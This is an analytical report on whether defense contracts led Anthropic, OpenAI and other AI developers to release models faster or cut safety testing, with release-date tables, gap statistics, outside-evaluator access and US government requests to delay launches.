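In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders much more access than before. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with access agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

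People with this kind of access can see whether a team dropped a test or ran out of time, which a system card may not reveal. They could in principle also see a sales manager's email about a Pentagon deadline. They might not publish it, though, because a company would call details of its defense work confidential.

Defense ties are an unlikely cause. By October Anthropic had lost nearly all its classified Pentagon work and OpenAI had kept its own, yet they took much the same step a month apart. The break-in at Hugging Face is a more obvious reason. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in its own hacking tests, and in August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their investigation of the break-in. After these events, neither company could easily ask the public to trust its testing.

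### What the companies have not disclosed

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it agree that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in matters of safety and security. On paper, then, Pentagon money should play no part in its safety decisions. But a director who believed that arming the United States with good AI served the mission could still give weight to a Pentagon request.

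Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed the Pentagon contract. The lawyers behind Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose this, and to explain when and why the committee had delayed models, in its first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October 2026. They also pointed out that the committee consists of part-time board members and has no known staff of its own, so it may not have had time to study a contract that OpenAI negotiated in three days.

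Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases and reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's safety policy. If a Pentagon deadline ever conflicted with a round of tests, that person should have seen both. Anthropic has published none of these contract reviews. However, it warned the Pentagon that Claude wasn't ready for autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with cutting tests to please the customer.

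## Release dates with and without a defense contract

Developers publish their release dates, so launches are easier to check than testing. If the 2025 awards sped up the four winners, they should have launched models faster after July 2025 than before, and developers without an award should not have kept pace. The four winners did speed up, but how they compare with the others depends on a small choice in how the pace is calculated. Anthropic kept launching models at about the same pace after it lost its Pentagon work. In the known cases where the US government intervened in a launch, it wanted the developer to wait or to narrow access.

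### Launches since January 2024

A model counts if it had a new name or number and was its developer's most capable publicly available model at release. Previews count if ordinary customers could use them. The comparison group is three developers without a 2025 defense award: Meta, Mistral of France and DeepSeek of China. Meta is an imperfect comparison because it backs Scale AI, which has a large Pentagon contract.

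| Developer | Launches before 14 July 2025 | Launches after 14 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar 2024), 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun 2024), 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb 2025), Opus 4 (22 May 2025) | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug 2025), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov), Opus 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (13 May 2024), o1 (12 Sep 2024), GPT-4.5 (27 Feb 2025), o3 (16 Apr 2025) | GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025), 5.1 (12 Nov), 5.2 (11 Dec), 5.4 (5 Mar 2026), 5.5 (23 Apr), 5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), 6.2 Astra (17 Nov) |
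| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (8 Feb 2024), 1.5 Pro (9 Apr 2024), 2.0 Pro (5 Feb 2025), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar 2025) | 3 Pro (18 Nov 2025), 3.1 Pro (19 Feb 2026), 4 Argon (13 Oct 2026) |
| xAI | Grok-1.5 (15 May 2024), 2 (13 Aug 2024), 3 (17 Feb 2025), 4 (9 Jul 2025) | 4.1 (17 Nov 2025), 4.20 (17 Feb 2026), 4.5 (about 9 Jul), 4.6 (about 15 Aug) |
| Meta | Llama 3 (18 Apr 2024), 3.1 (23 Jul 2024), 4 (5 Apr 2025) | Muse Spark (8 Apr 2026), Muse Spark 1.1 (about 9 Jul), Muse Wonder (12 Oct) |
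| Mistral | Large (26 Feb 2024), Large 2 (24 Jul 2024) | Large 3 (2 Dec 2025), Large 4 (about 5 Oct 2026) |
| DeepSeek | V2 (6 May 2024), V2.5 (5 Sep 2024), V3 (26 Dec 2024), R1 (20 Jan 2025) | V3.1 (21 Aug 2025), V3.2 (29 Sep 2025), V4 (24 Apr 2026) |

Most of the Claude dates since September 2025 come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, and the Gemini 4 Argon date comes from Google's developer changelog. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives OpenAI's latest date. The two late Grok dates and the Mistral Large 4 date could be off by a week or two. The GPT-6 Astra date is the day a limited group of customers got access.

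The list leaves out models made only for coding, cheaper models that nearly matched an existing one (such as Claude Opus 5 and Llama 3.3), and updates that kept the same version number. It may also be missing a few minor versions, especially from Google, xAI and DeepSeek, which would make the gaps between their releases look too long.

### Gaps between launches

A gap is the number of days between a developer's launch and its next one. Claude 3 Opus launched on 4 March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June, a gap of 108 days. Each gap counts toward the period in which it ended.

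| Developer | Gaps ending before 14 July 2025, in days | Median | Gaps ending after, in days | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 108, 249, 87 | 108 | 75, 55, 56, 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 69 | 69 |
| OpenAI | 122, 168, 48 | 122 | 113, 97, 29, 84, 49, 77, 56, 75 | 76 |
| Google | 61, 302, 48 | 61 | 238, 93, 236 | 236 |
| xAI | 90, 188, 142 | 142 | 131, 92, 142, 37 | 111.5 |
| **Award holders together** | 12 gaps | **115** | 24 gaps | **75** |
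| Meta | 96, 256 | 176 | 368, 92, 95 | 95 |
| Mistral | 149 | 149 | 496, 307 | 401.5 |
| DeepSeek | 122, 112, 25 | 112 | 213, 39, 207 | 207 |
| **Others together** | 6 gaps | **117** | 8 gaps | **210** |

Each median is the average of the two middle gaps when the gaps are sorted by length. For the award holders, the median fell from 115 days in the earlier period (the average of 108 and 122) to 75 days in the later one (both middle gaps were 75). For the other developers, it rose from 117 days (the average of 112 and 122) to 210 days (the average of 207 and 213).

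The typical gap between releases fell by 35 percent for developers with a defense contract and grew by 79 percent for those without one. Taken at face value, this is good evidence that the contracts push developers to release faster.

But every developer has one gap that began before July 2025 and ended after it, and most of those days may have nothing to do with the awards. Mistral's 496-day gap started almost a year before the awards. Without these seven gaps, the award holders' median falls from 115 days before July 2025 to 71.5 days after, or 38 percent, and the others' falls from 117 to 95 days, or 19 percent. By this measure both groups sped up, and the difference between them depends on five gaps at three companies. Leaving out the long gaps also skews the comparison, because Meta did go a year without a new top model while it rebuilt its AI division after a poor reception for Llama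 4.

The individual companies don't fit the theory much better. Google's gaps between releases got longer after its award, but that result is especially shaky because it depends on leaving out Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* put that model's general release on 19 May 2026. Counting it would cut Google's later median from 236 days to 120, though the award holders' combined median would stay at 75. Meta didn't win an award, yet its last two gaps were about half its earlier median. Anthropic's biggest speedup, from 249 days between releases to 87, came before its award.

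Version numbers also mean different things at different companies. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to 5.2 in 29 days, while Google took 238 days to go from Gemini 2.5 to 3. A company that splits the same progress into more releases looks faster in a table like this, even if its customers don't get better models any sooner.

### A faster industry

AI developers across the industry have been releasing more models. LLM Gateway's *When every LLM was released*, a catalog from a company that resells access to models, lists 49 models from 2024, 186 from 2025 and 184 from 2026 up to 9 October. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 238, or 28 percent more than 2025. The count includes image generators and minor variants, and it surely exaggerates the jump from 2024, because a reseller's catalog probably omits many older models that nobody buys any more. Still, very few of the 55 providers listed have a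 Pentagon contract.

More computing power and AI help with development are the most likely causes of faster releases. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and for the first time other models had a significant role in supervising the training. At Anthropic, the coding agent Claude Code wrote most of Cowork, an agent for office work. Tools like these save time at any company that has them. They improved greatly while the Pentagon contracts were running, so comparing release dates can't separate their effect from that of the contracts.

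### Anthropic after the break

Anthropic gives a comparison inside a single company, before and after the government cut it off on 27 February 2026. These are the models it launched afterwards:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organizations only |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Everyone |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Everyone |
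| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Everyone, with filters on some topics |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Approved users only |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Everyone |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Everyone |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (and Mythos 5.1) | Everyone for Fable, approved users for Mythos |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Everyone |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Everyone |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Everyone |
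| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (and Mythos 5.2) | Everyone for Fable, approved users for Mythos |

Anthropic launched six models for the general public in the 228 days between the award and the break, or one every 38 days. In the 281 days from the break to 5 December, it launched ten, or one every 28 days. By that count, it released models about a third faster after losing its contract. Four of the ten came between 1 September and 7 October, when the Pentagon had already moved most of its classified work to other suppliers.

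Counting only top models shows less change. Anthropic's gaps between releases were 75, 55, 56 and 73 days before the break, and 70, 42, 12, 84 and 69 days after it. The median rose from 64.5 days to 69, but the average fell from 65 to 55. At OpenAI, which kept its contracts, the median fell from 97 days to 75 and the average from 80 to 68. The averages fell by the same 14 percent at both companies. With only five gaps after the break, ranging from 12 to 84 days, neither Anthropic's median nor its average is strong evidence, although the medians alone would suggest that the contract had an effect, since Anthropic slowed slightly while OpenAI sped up.

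A real effect could also be too small to detect in that scatter. In the simple model of testing time, the Pentagon's money moves each launch up by somewhere between minutes and a few days, and a three-day change wouldn't be visible in these gaps. The dates show that losing the contract didn't cause a large slowdown, but they can't establish much more.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Anthropic must have begun work on the models it launched in April and May before the break, and the ban took effect only gradually. If Anthropic still hoped to win the work back, any pressure from defense contracts to release faster would have continued. That pressure would be hard to distinguish from ordinary competition, since Anthropic wanted to beat OpenAI anyway.

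### What the companies say sets the date

Executives and spokespeople have publicly cited rivals, safety work and government requests as reasons for launching when they did or for waiting, but none is on record citing a defense customer.

The release dates best support competition from rivals as the reason developers release faster. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) credits Google's Gemini 3 with setting off "a flurry of model announcements". Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 seventeen days after Opus 4.5. Altman had declared a "code red" inside OpenAI in early December because of Google's progress. No company can train a model in three weeks, so GPT-5.2 must already have been in development, but Gemini 3 could well have determined the week of its release. A developer rushing to release a nearly finished model might also drop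 a test.

The same thing happened in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) described OpenAI as battling Anthropic for the most powerful model, and said that Meta and SpaceXAI (the merged company behind Grok) had both updated their models that week. Of these four companies, only Meta has never had a Pentagon agreement for classified networks, yet it released its update in the same week as OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Techzine reported that GPT-6 was expected earlier than planned, possibly to answer Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 came eight weeks later.

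Analysts also judge developers on pace. In September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) told its business readers that OpenAI's cadence had fallen off "the breakneck pace by rivals". Measured by the time between top-model releases, OpenAI was only about a week slower than Anthropic and much faster than Google and xAI. A company about to sell shares to the public still has to worry about such remarks.

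However, OpenAI and Anthropic both now say that safety can delay a release. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Both statements appear in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The words "could" and "may" commit the companies to little. The training delay is more useful evidence because it had already happened.

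### Models that developers held back

Since April 2026, the developers have been withholding their strongest models, which would be unlikely if the main effect of defense money were to speed up releases.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to organizations that would use it to find and fix security flaws. It waited 63 days before selling a model of that class, Fable 5, to the public. Fable 5 has filters that pass questions on some topics to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that without them people could misuse the model's hacking skills "to cause serious damage". Anthropic therefore spent at least part of the two months building safeguards, even though it had strong commercial reasons to respond with its best model when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in that period.

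OpenAI followed the same pattern in September, releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers in a program called Daybreak before ordinary subscribers. Google put Gemini 4 Argon on general sale in October but kept a version with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work for approved customers, according to Google Cloud.

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that by November Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Mills' sources are anonymous, but neither company's statement disputed the main claim. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had written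 in September that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

All this counts against the idea that contracts drive public releases, but a model that the public can't buy may still be available to the government. The National Security Agency reportedly had Mythos within two weeks of its announcement. A developer that can sell a powerful model to agencies and a few vetted companies earns money while it waits, so each day of delay costs it less. In the simple model of testing time, a lower cost of delay makes the best testing period longer. Defense customers might therefore make it easier to postpone a public launch, while the military receives less-tested models first. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but it fits the companies' 2026 launches better than a simple rush to release publicly does.

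### When governments asked

In June 2026 the US government intervened in the launches of both leading developers within two weeks.

Anthropic's case came first. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department issued an order barring anyone who isn't a US national from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) attributed the order to warnings that the models' hacking skills threatened national security.

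Officials approached OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6. Altman told staff on 24 June that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that it would approve access "customer by customer". According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House's cyber and science offices, not the Pentagon, which suggests officials were worried about hacking.

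OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June. Its public wording was milder than Altman's. 9to5Mac quoted the company as saying it had "shared with the government" which partners were taking part. OpenAI complied, but it wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* reprinted that objection.

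OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. If a day's delay costs OpenAI $10.9 million, the middle figure used earlier, the wait cost about $142 million, or about 70 times what the Pentagon had publicly committed under OpenAI's prototype agreement. Altman said the company made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, and called the government's technical abilities impressive. It is unclear what the changes were. Nextgov asked OpenAI whether it had altered the model itself, but got no reply in time for its article, *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026).

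OpenAI, which had Pentagon contracts, got a request, while the company the Pentagon had blacklisted got an order. Timing explains much of the difference, because Fable 5 was already on sale and officials could still hope to persuade OpenAI. Officials may well also deal less formally with a supplier on good terms, but two cases are too few to establish that.

The rules for the next launch are still unclear. The voluntary review in Trump's June order lasts 30 days. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished a framework for those tests in August but did not publish it. The review would be a long wait for Anthropic or OpenAI, which launch a new top model about every ten weeks, but it would not have to lengthen the time between launches if the developer ran its own tests during the same 30 days.

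In September the White House made a request that could have reduced testing by outsiders. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, until US officials had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the explanation "because they're American companies". If the launch date stays fixed, the British testers have less time, and the public loses a second opinion from people who don't answer to Washington. If the developer waits for both reviews, the launch comes later.

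No government is publicly known to have asked a developer to release a model to the public sooner. The closest examples are Hegseth's 30-day rule and his threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but neither concerned public release dates. Requests to hurry could have gone unreported, since they would be more embarrassing to disclose than requests to wait and officials could make them in classified meetings. However, the requests to wait became public within days, partly because Altman told his own staff.
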